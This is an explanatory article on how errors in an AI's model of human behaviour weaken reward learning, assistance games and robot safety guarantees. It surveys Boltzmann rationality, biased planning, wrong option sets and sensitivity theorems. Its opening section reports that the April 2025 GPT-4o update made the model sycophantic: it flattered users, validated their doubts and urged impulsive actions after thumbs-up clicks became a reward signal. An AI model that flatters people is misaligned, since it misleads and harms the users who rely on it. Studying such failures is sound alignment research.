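# How errors in an AI's model of human behavior affect its safety and alignment guarantees

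## Human models and the guarantees built on them

A human model is a computer system's assumption about how a person's goals lead to their actions or judgments. A system needs one to infer what people want from what they do, or to predict what they will do next. Many proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) include a proof that the system will do what people want, defer to them or avoid harming them, but the proof holds only if people behave as the human model describes. Misspecification is a difference between the model and how people actually behave.

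A misreading of this sort contributed to a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. People sometimes click thumbs-up because a response agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem and that the click data likely amplified it. Small trials with live users did not reveal the problem because those users liked the new model. A few expert testers had felt that something was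 slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to short-term feedback and to neglect of how people's interactions with the chatbot "evolve over time".

This could happen without anyone writing down a human model, because using clicks as a score already assumes an implicit one, in which people click thumbs-up on the responses that serve them best.

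### Rewards, policies and the Boltzmann formula

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying things and receiving scores. At each step, the world is in some state, an agent takes an action, and the world moves to another state. A reward function describes what the agent wants by giving each step a numerical score. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so ten points five steps ahead are worth about 5.9 points now if γ = 0.9 and about 0.3 if γ = 0.5. The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action and choosing as well as possible from then on.

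In these terms a human model is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model and treat three versions as standard. One has people acting optimally. Another has them maximizing reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The third is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

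P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b open to the person. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect rationality.

A diner is choosing between two restaurants, one worth 3 points and the other 2. At β = 1, the formula gives the better restaurant a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73 percent. At β = 4, it gives e¹²/(e¹² + e⁸), or 98 percent. For a given β, only the one-point gap matters, because any amount added to both values cancels out.

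A system that learns from behavior runs this calculation backwards, inferring the gap from the fact that the diner picks the first restaurant 73 times in 100. If it assumes β = 1, it infers a gap of one point; if it assumes β = 4, a quarter of a point. Using the wrong β is harmless if it scales every gap by the same factor, because the ranking of plans stays the same. But if the diner chooses restaurants carelessly and doctors carefully, a system that assumes a single β will give the wrong relative weight to the two kinds of preference.

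*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula from the modest premise that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. It assumes nothing else about the person, so the distribution over choices is as random as the premise permits. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. The paper also shows that many kinds of behavior can be modeled as choices in the same way. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have performed the task. Switching a robot off is a choice between the path it was about to take and one in which it stops where it is.

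Comparisons fit most directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people choose the better of two responses, a program called a reward model learns to score responses from those choices, and training then pushes the chatbot toward high scores. The usual reward model, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), turns this into

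P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Fixing β at 1 costs nothing here, because the scores can stretch or shrink to absorb any other constant value. The assumption that people choose noisily in line with one underlying score remains, and it is the same assumption that a robot makes when it learns from demonstrations.

### Three kinds of system that depend on a human model

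Reward learning infers a reward function from what people do or prefer. Its forms include RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which works from observed behavior. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the usual procedure as searching for the reward function under which the observed actions would have been most probable, with a human model supplying the probabilities. Given enough data, this is supposed to find the true reward function, so that a machine maximizing it does what the person wants, even in situations the person never demonstrated. But the inference depends on the human model, so if the person's real policy differs from the assumed one, the best-fitting reward function may not be the true one.

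In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows at the start, so the machine learns the goal while acting. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this removes the incentive RLHF creates to fool a rater, because the machine does well only by serving the real goal. The game also gives the machine a reason to find out what the person wants, and the off-switch game extends that reasoning to whether a machine will let a person shut it down. But building an assistant requires computing a best response, the machine policy that does best given one fixed human policy, and that human policy is a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant on a Minecraft building task with more than 10^400 possible goals, using a simulated builder based on imitation of recorded play. With the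 assistant's help, the simulated builder needed 158 block placements and removals instead of 200. The assistant also saved real participants work, which is better evidence that the simulated builder was close enough to a human one for this task.

Theorems about assistance games can require much more of the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that over many rounds the average reward of the human and the AI approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The result applies only if the human runs a particular learning algorithm, which computes a plan for both players from all the preferences so far and then plays the human's half of it.

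Interaction-aware control is planning that predicts how a person will react to the machine's own actions. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the example of a self-driving car merging onto a highway. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles may never get to merge. Dragan's car instead assumes that the other driver takes its plan as given and responds in whatever way is best for that driver. It predicts the response to each plan it might follow, picks the plan that leads to the best outcome for itself given that response, carries out the first step and plans again. The human model therefore includes both the assumption that the driver responds optimally and the driver's reward function, which the researchers had learned beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An error in the reward function can change how the car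 drives. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists deadlocks and collisions as possible results of a wrong model of human motion.

Some controllers also come with a safety certificate, which is a proof that a planned motion avoids harm, or a bound on the probability of harm, under stated assumptions. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built one for a small quadcopter flying in a room where someone is walking. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each step the person might take next, and chaining those steps gives the probability of each place the person might be at each later moment. The planner accepts only flight paths whose total collision probability stays below 1 percent, with an allowance for how far wind and inertia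 can push the quadcopter off its path. Unlike Dragan's car, the planner assumes the person does not react to the robot.

### Which promise rests on which assumption

Three assumptions recur across these systems: Boltzmann rationality, fixed preferences, and stationary behavior. Fixed preferences means that one reward function underlies everything the person does while the system is learning or helping. Stationary behavior means that how the person's actions depend on the state and the goal does not change over time or in response to the machine. A person with fixed preferences can still violate stationarity, for instance by getting better at the task or by starting to act for the machine's benefit.

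| Promise | Boltzmann rationality | Fixed preferences | Stationary behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL recovers the reward function behind observed behavior | Yes, in one of the three standard versions | Yes | Yes |
| A reward model learned from comparisons scores responses as people value them | Yes, in its Bradley–Terry form | Yes, one score per response | Yes |
| The Minecraft assistant is a best response to the builder | No, but the assumed human policy has to be the right one | Yes, one goal per building session | Yes |
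| The repeated assistance game reaches about 63 percent of the best joint reward | No, the human runs a prescribed algorithm | No, but preferences may not change in response to play | No, behavior changes as the algorithm prescribes |
| The merging car picks its best plan given the driver's reaction | No, the driver responds perfectly | Yes, learned in advance | No, the driver reacts to the car, by a fixed rule |
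| The quadcopter keeps collision risk under 1 percent | Yes, with β estimated during flight | Yes | In part: β may drift, but the person ignores the robot |

A "no" in the table seldom means that a guarantee is safer. For example, the repeated assistance game avoids all three standard assumptions, but it instead requires people to do something that hardly anyone would do unprompted.

### Random noise and systematic error

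The Boltzmann formula accounts for one kind of human error, random slips that are independent of one another. Suppose the diner with the 73 percent preference chooses as the formula describes. Over ten visits, the diner might choose the better restaurant five times or nine, and the gap inferred from those choices could be far off. Over ten thousand visits, the inferred gap will typically be within a few hundredths of a point of the truth, because independent slips average out as the data grows.

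Now suppose the diner picks the worse restaurant 73 percent of the time because it comes first in a phone app. A system that doesn't account for the app will infer that the worse restaurant is worth a point more. Data from ten thousand more visits would only increase its confidence in this wrong estimate. Similarly, more thumbs-up clicks from users who reward agreement would not have corrected GPT-4o.

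*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows that repeated errors also make predictions less accurate. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the reward function is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann distribution to whole policies rather than single journeys, so four days of route A become evidence of a habit. A system that could revise the reward function might instead conclude that the commuter enjoys route A, which could be just as wrong.

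A wrong model of human behavior can leave an AI with a worse estimate of a person's rewards than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this when they simulated people with built-in biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferred their rewards as if their errors were merely random. They used simulations because real people's true reward functions are unknown, so the inferences couldn't be checked. Most of the simulations were set in small artificial worlds.

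In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2023), Skalse and Abate describe studying such errors in the limit of infinite data, where there is no sampling noise. Some of the remaining error may come from ambiguity, since several reward functions can produce exactly the same behavior even under a correct human model. The rest comes from misspecification. They doubt that anyone will eliminate it outside very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. Dragan has used the noisily rational model for years, but says "It can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong" in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*.

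### What a false premise does to a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind assumes that people behave as the model describes. If they don't, the proof gives no reason to expect that the system will do what its designers promise, though the system may still work well for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

Dragan reports a case in which a robot's false model of people did little harm because the robot corrected for each departure from its plan before the departures could build up. In an online study, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot that modeled each of them as a perfect collaborator, following the best joint plan. People depart from such a plan almost at once, but a robot that recomputed the plan after each of their moves finished the task with them significantly faster than one that stuck to its original plan.

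The quadcopter example has the opposite outcome. If the person steps around an obstacle that the robot has not detected, a version with a fixed, high β keeps predicting a straight walk and can fly dangerously close. Its computed collision risk may still be under 1 percent, because that figure is calculated from the model's predictions of the person. Fisac and colleagues respond by lowering β whenever the person's movements look improbable, which spreads out the predictions and makes the robot keep its distance. They also acknowledge that "any theoretical guarantee is tied to the model it is based on". *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still lists the fidelity of the model among the conditions for guarantees about robots near people.

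Someone deciding whether to rely on a guarantee needs to know how fast its conclusion weakens as human behavior departs from the model, and whether the system can detect the departure in time to respond. Robustness theorems are meant to bound how fast the conclusion weakens. Learning only that the guarantee's premise is false is little help, because for human models it nearly always is.

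## How a wrong model of behavior produces a wrong reward

To infer a reward from behavior, a system starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior, which is the probability it gives each candidate before seeing the person act. Then it observes an action. For every candidate, the human model supplies the probability that a person with that reward function would have taken the action. This probability is the candidate's likelihood. The system multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a reward function R and an action a in state s,

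P(R | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, R) · P(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(a | s, R) is the human model.

The observed behavior and the designer's model of the person are both fixed, so the system has to adjust its estimate of the reward function to explain what the person did. Many systems also estimate how random the person's choices are. If a bias leads someone to act in a way the model doesn't expect, the system will attribute the action to what the person wants or to chance.

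### A near reward and a far one

Suppose someone can reach a reward of 3 points in one step or a reward of 10 points in five steps, and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.5 per step. The near reward is worth 1.5 points to them now and the far one about 0.3, so they take the near one.

A learner watches this and assumes γ = 0.95, so it values the near reward at 2.85 points now and a far reward of x points at 0.774x. Since the person passed up the far reward, the learner concludes that x is less than about 3.7, which rules out the true value of 10. With the right discount, it would have concluded only that x is less than 48, which is true but not very informative.

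The mistake matters once the learner acts for the person. If a robot could fetch the far reward at once for a 4-point penalty, the person would gain 6 points overall, but a robot using the inferred reward would not fetch it. This is true whether steep discounting is a mistake or a preference, because the far reward is worth 10 points on arrival either way.

Allowing for random slips does not help. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they take the near reward about 77 percent of the time. As the data grows, a learner with the right β but the wrong discount will settle on a value of about 2.1 for the far reward. It then ranks the two rewards in the wrong order, so it would deliver the worse one if it could deliver either immediately.

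Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, simulate a similar mistake with a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. She loses 1 point for doing the work, whichever day she does it, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. One learner assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from random slips. After she has waited six days, it infers with very high confidence that finishing is worth less than 1 point to her. When she finishes on the ninth day, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because it now attributes her behavior to random slips. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over the near future and gentle over the far future, and never becomes confident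 that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

A wrong reward can also predict behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts correctly 99 percent of the time.

### Biased planning

Short-sightedness is one of many biases that a learner can mistake for a preference. To compare them, Chan and colleagues built their simulated people out of the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a perfect planner:

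V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

For each action a, the planner averages the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′ over the states the action may lead to. It then picks the action with the highest average.

Chan and colleagues modeled eight biases by changing one part of the equation at a time. Softening the maximum makes the modeled person commit Boltzmann-style mistakes. Changing the probabilities makes the person too optimistic, or makes them overestimate their control over chance events. Changing r makes them feel losses and gains unequally. Another change makes them care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total. The last three biases are discounting the future too steeply, looking only a few steps ahead, and discounting hyperbolically.

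The main tests used 20 small random worlds and 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person took up to 30 steps, and a learner updated its probabilities exactly, using Bayes' rule. The learner's score was the final probability it gave to the true reward function. Because the researchers chose both the person's bias and the learner's model, they could separate the harm done by a bias from the harm done by misjudging it.

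When the learner knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight biases, all except unequal feelings about gains and losses, could make inference better than it was with a perfectly rational person. These seven helped only at some strengths, and extreme versions often made inference worse.

Rational people often act the same way even when they want different things, so their behavior can reveal little about their goals. In one grid world, a large reward lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward is worth either 1 point or nothing. A rational walker always detours around the hole toward the large reward. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth something, so the walker's path reveals its value. Similarly, in a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions, and the learner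 did barely better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways, which gave the learner as much information, on average, as narrowing the four candidates to two.

Random mistakes can help an observer infer a person's reward. A perfectly rational diner always picks the better restaurant, so an observer can't tell from their choices how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational diner sometimes picks the worse one, but does so less often when the difference in reward is larger. An observer who knows β, the parameter for how rational the diner is, can therefore infer that difference from how often the diner makes this mistake.

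All of this depends on the learner having the right model of behavior. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference on the same biased people with a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than changing the bias had under the right model. In the grid world, the learner again made the near-and-far mistake. A walker who could see only four steps ahead went to the closer reward, and the learner inferred that the distant one could not be much better.

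A rough model of the bias may be enough to avoid the worst of these errors. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann learner. So did a learner that assumed steep discounting when the person was looking only a few steps ahead. For designers, this suggests finding out what kind of error people make before measuring it precisely. But each simulated person had a single, constant bias, and the researchers specified its type for the learner. Real people have several biases at once, and estimating a bias from behavior is harder than working from a known type.

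### Options the person did not have or notice

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options open to the person, so a learner has to assume what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when it assumes the wrong ones. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, not having noticed a cheaper, fuller packet in the shop. If the sum includes only the packet the shopper noticed, the probability of buying it is 1 whatever the shopper likes, so the purchase is no evidence of their preferences. A robot that includes both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A learner can make a similar mistake about a person's abilities. Steinhardt and Evans note that if it wrongly believes someone could have taken an action, it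 may infer that the person strongly wanted not to.

Some of these errors are easy to catch. If the person chooses an option that the robot's model had ruled out, the robot can detect that the model is wrong and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases in which the choice looks possible under the model. They sort these cases by whether the person could choose the best option and by how the real and assumed sets of options overlap.

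The experiments tested each class of error on four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred from that route how the person felt about lava and about time spent walking. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Class | Best option open to the person? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
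|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All the real ones, plus others | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the real ones, plus others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All the real ones, plus others | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Some of the real ones, plus others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The averages come from a minority of bad cases, the worst of which, in class B3, had a regret of 24.7 points.

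When the best option was open to the person, a robot's mistake about which options they had did little harm on average. In class A2 it could even help. The robot wrongly thinks the person rejected options they never had, but it correctly infers that those options are worse than the one they chose. Swapping the real and assumed sets turns class A2 into class A1 and flips the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both ways of assigning the sets are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

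If the person had at least two options, only class B3 can completely reverse the inference. For a complete reversal, the person's choice must look like the worst option in the robot's set. This can't happen in the A classes, where the person chose the best option of all, or in B2, where the robot's set still includes the worse options the person rejected. In B3, the robot can leave out everything the person rejected and add better options they never had. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other poor route and included shorter ones with less lava. The chosen route was therefore the longest in the set and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava. The peanut purchase is a B2 case, but the inference is reversed because the shopper was aware of only one option.

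Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This approach limits the worst case, but the extra options can cause errors. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", but the robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This one extra route led to a regret of 0.67. The researchers drew most of the other sets at random, so their averages do not show how often each class would arise with real people.

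### False beliefs about how the world works

People can also mislead a learner when they are wrong about what their actions will do, even if they choose well among their real options. For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing that it has closed. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner will infer that the person wanted a walk if it assumes they knew the café was closed.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, simulated a person who rated a robot's routes across a grid with one good corner and one bad corner. The person wrongly believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and vice versa. Two learners that assumed the person understood the robot inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated users with scrambled beliefs about the controls. Standard IRL could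 not recover these users' rewards unless the learner first estimated what they believed about the controls.

That real people's feedback shifts with their beliefs in this way was largely an assumption until *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested it on 211 people, most of them university students. Participants helped an elf plan a path to a cookie across a map full of holes. Half saw the map as dry grass and half as ice. The researchers then told a random half of the participants that the ground was stable and the rest that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so participants could not learn from the results.

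Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the holes. Then they gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two paths, dragging a path to improve it, and placing obstacles to stop the elf partway and make it plan again. The researchers scored each response by whether it was closer to the best path for slippery ground or the one for stable ground.

The instructions changed what people believed, and people who thought the ground more dangerous gave feedback that favored safer paths. The slip rating accounted for about 0.59 standard deviations of the instructions' effect on grass and 0.33 on ice. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed among the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove it. The instructions also shifted feedback in ways the rating did not capture. One question may be too crude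 a measure of belief, or some participants may have done what the wording hinted at.

The experiment shows that false beliefs affect feedback even when the goal stays fixed. Shaheen and colleagues did not run a reward learner on the responses, so the experiment does not show how wrong the resulting reward would be. Gong and Zhang had already run one in a much smaller study, with 12 valid responses for each of two robots. Participants rated a wheeled or a humanoid robot as it fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain and sometimes under an umbrella that might make it spill the coffee. When asked directly, participants reported more concern about the humanoid getting wet. A learner that assumed they understood the robots inferred the reverse, while one that also estimated their beliefs inferred the correct order. The study illustrates the problem more than it measures it, because it had few participants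 and used one survey question as a proxy for their true preferences.

### Errors that shrink, distort or invert the reward

The mildest error is a wrong but constant β, which rescales the inferred reward without changing the ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the scaling factor is the true β divided by the assumed one, so assuming that people are more reliable than they are shrinks the reward. The reward's scale matters when the learner weighs it against something measured separately. In the restaurant example, a learner that infers a gap of a quarter point instead of one point won't pay a half-point taxi fare to get the diner to the better restaurant.

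Errors that vary with the situation distort the reward, because they change some values more than others. Sometimes no reward function fits the behavior. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learner the true reward function and let it estimate noise, discounting and an added bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the destination. The original driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the model largely avoided one of them.

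A learner infers an inverted reward when its assumed model makes the person's action most probable under goals opposed to their real ones. Swapped controls, B3 option sets, and ordinary distortions that grow large enough can all cause this. In the near-and-far example with Boltzmann choices, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 when the person's is 0.9 infers a far reward of about 7.8 points, which is too low but still well above the near reward's 3. If the person's true discount falls below about 0.69, the learner ranks the near reward above the far one.

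## What the theorems say about small errors in the human model

Every human model is somewhat wrong, so the safety of reward learning depends heavily on whether an AI with a nearly correct model will infer a nearly correct reward. If it will, advances in psychology make reward learning safer. Otherwise, a designer could describe people almost perfectly and still build a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

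Theorems from two groups reach different but compatible conclusions about small errors in the human model, because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible and what counts as a large mistake. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model can cause only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error can leave a learner with no useful guarantee.

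### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by one or more numbers, θ, such as the gap in value between two restaurants. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the best-fitting θ, which the learner picks, and the true one. The error in the human model is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a person takes action a with probability q(a) and the model predicts p(a), the divergence is

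KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_a q(a) · ln(q(a) / p(a))

The divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right. If one restaurant is worth 3 points more to a diner than another, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that they pick the better one 95.3 percent of the time. If they actually pick it 92 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.01.

The first theorem shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model, any set of observed actions and any limit, however small, on the divergence between the model and the person's behavior. In every such case, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate rewards.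 The observed actions need not be unusual for this person, since each is the action with the highest probability density.

An example from the paper's appendix amounts to a person setting a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. Low settings are worth more if θ is near 0, and high settings are worth more if θ is near 1. The learner sees the person set the dial once, to exactly 1, and infers that θ is near 1. The real person behaves as the learner assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, settings in a tiny interval next to 1 become a billion times more likely. Someone who knew about this exception would infer from the same setting that θ is near 0.

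The quirk barely changes the person's overall behavior, because the sliver can be as narrow as we like. If it covers half a trillionth of the dial, the person lands in it about 3 times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.006. This makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds. A learner that saw a few hundred of this person's settings would almost certainly infer a low θ, since nearly all of them would fall outside the sliver. Hong and colleagues also note that their proof generally places the person's bias exactly where the data happen to lie, and that the data may not represent what the person usually does.

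### A bound that holds on average

Their second theorem concerns the data a person would typically produce. If θ* is the true reward and θ̂ the inferred one, then

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL]

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward. The right side averages the divergence over the states the person visits, using only the true reward. Halving the average divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

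The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of an action, plotted against θ, to curve downward everywhere with a second derivative of −c or below. When c is large, the probability of an action falls sharply as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, so we can estimate θ precisely from behavior.

With unlimited data, the bound follows in a few steps. The true reward, combined with the wrong human model, fits the person's behavior imperfectly, and the shortfall is exactly the KL divergence. The learner picks the reward that fits best, which can improve on the true reward's fit by at most that shortfall. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least (c/2)·d². If d is the true reward's distance, then (c/2)·d² ≤ KL, which rearranges to the bound. This argument needs strong log-concavity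 only in the assumed model, which a designer can check. Hong and colleagues also assume it of the person's real policy, which is much harder to check.

For a choice between two options, let θ be the gap in value and P the Boltzmann probability of choosing the better option, with β = 1. The second derivative of the log-probability is −P(1 − P), so c is the smallest value of P(1 − P) over the gaps the learner considers possible.

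| Largest possible gap | Probability of choosing the better option at that gap | c | Squared error allowed by a divergence of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.10 |
| 3 points | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3.0 |

Errors can come close to these limits. For the diner who picks the better restaurant 92 percent of the time, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2.44 points instead of 3, which is a squared error of 0.31 against a limit of 0.44. When a person is nearly certain to choose the better option, a small change in how often they choose it corresponds to a large change in the gap. So if the learner puts no ceiling on the gap, c falls to zero and the bound disappears.

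Strong log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid, for whom going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. Either range could explain why the person went up, and a slight error in the human model could move the learner's estimate from one range to the other. They found no such jumps in experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a computer game. But they warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a badly wrong reward without knowing it.

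Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. One covers short-sightedness. If the person discounts by γ* and the learner assumes γ̂, then

E[KL] ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The other covers false beliefs about what actions do. If Δ is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the next-state probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes, then

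E[KL] ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·Δ / (1 − γ)²

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they can be very large when people care about the distant future. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discounts of 0.99 and 0.98, the first formula limits the divergence to 200. A divergence of 0.01 can already matter, so this limit is too loose to be useful. To bring it down to 0.01, two discounts near 0.99 could differ by at most about a quarter of a millionth.

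### Different rewards that produce the same behavior

Strong log-concavity also requires every change in θ to change the person's behavior, but many changes to a reward function leave behavior the same.

Suppose someone can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. We can change any reward function for this person by adding 990 points for going to the café and subtracting 1,000 points for leaving it. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 990 points when the person chooses. The two cancel, and the person behaves exactly as before.

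This is an example of potential shaping. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the potential is 1,000 at the café and zero elsewhere. Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies and the behavior of an optimal or Boltzmann-rational person don't change.

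A second way to change a reward without changing behavior is to move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution.

If a learner allows every possible reward function, some of its candidates will always differ only by shaping. The log-probability of each action does not change between these candidates, so c is zero and the bound from Hong and colleagues gives no limit. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data determine a single θ. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases.

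They also object to measuring reward error by ordinary distance. Doubling every reward moves it a long way from the original without changing a single decision. Conversely, a very small reward function and its negative lie close together, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead, which takes three steps to compute:

1. For each reward function, find every other one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and keep the smallest, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared values.
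2. Rescale it to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A constant reward, which makes every policy equally good, is 0.5 from any reward that distinguishes between policies. The distance also limits the harm a machine can do by switching to a policy that an inferred reward rates at least as highly as the old one. The loss in true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

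### What each human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) started with a stricter standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the three standard human models, they derived exact conditions under which a learner with unlimited data but the wrong model still recovers a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward, or the same ranking of all policies.

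| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the full ranking of policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None, and even a correct model does not recover the ranking | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β, and nothing else | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | A wrong weight on the bonus, and nothing else | No simple description |

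The optimality model is so fragile because it treats every action a person takes as one of the best available. A single lapse changes which actions the learner infers are best. The Boltzmann model allows for lapses. The true β may even depend on the person's reward function, provided it is the same in every state.

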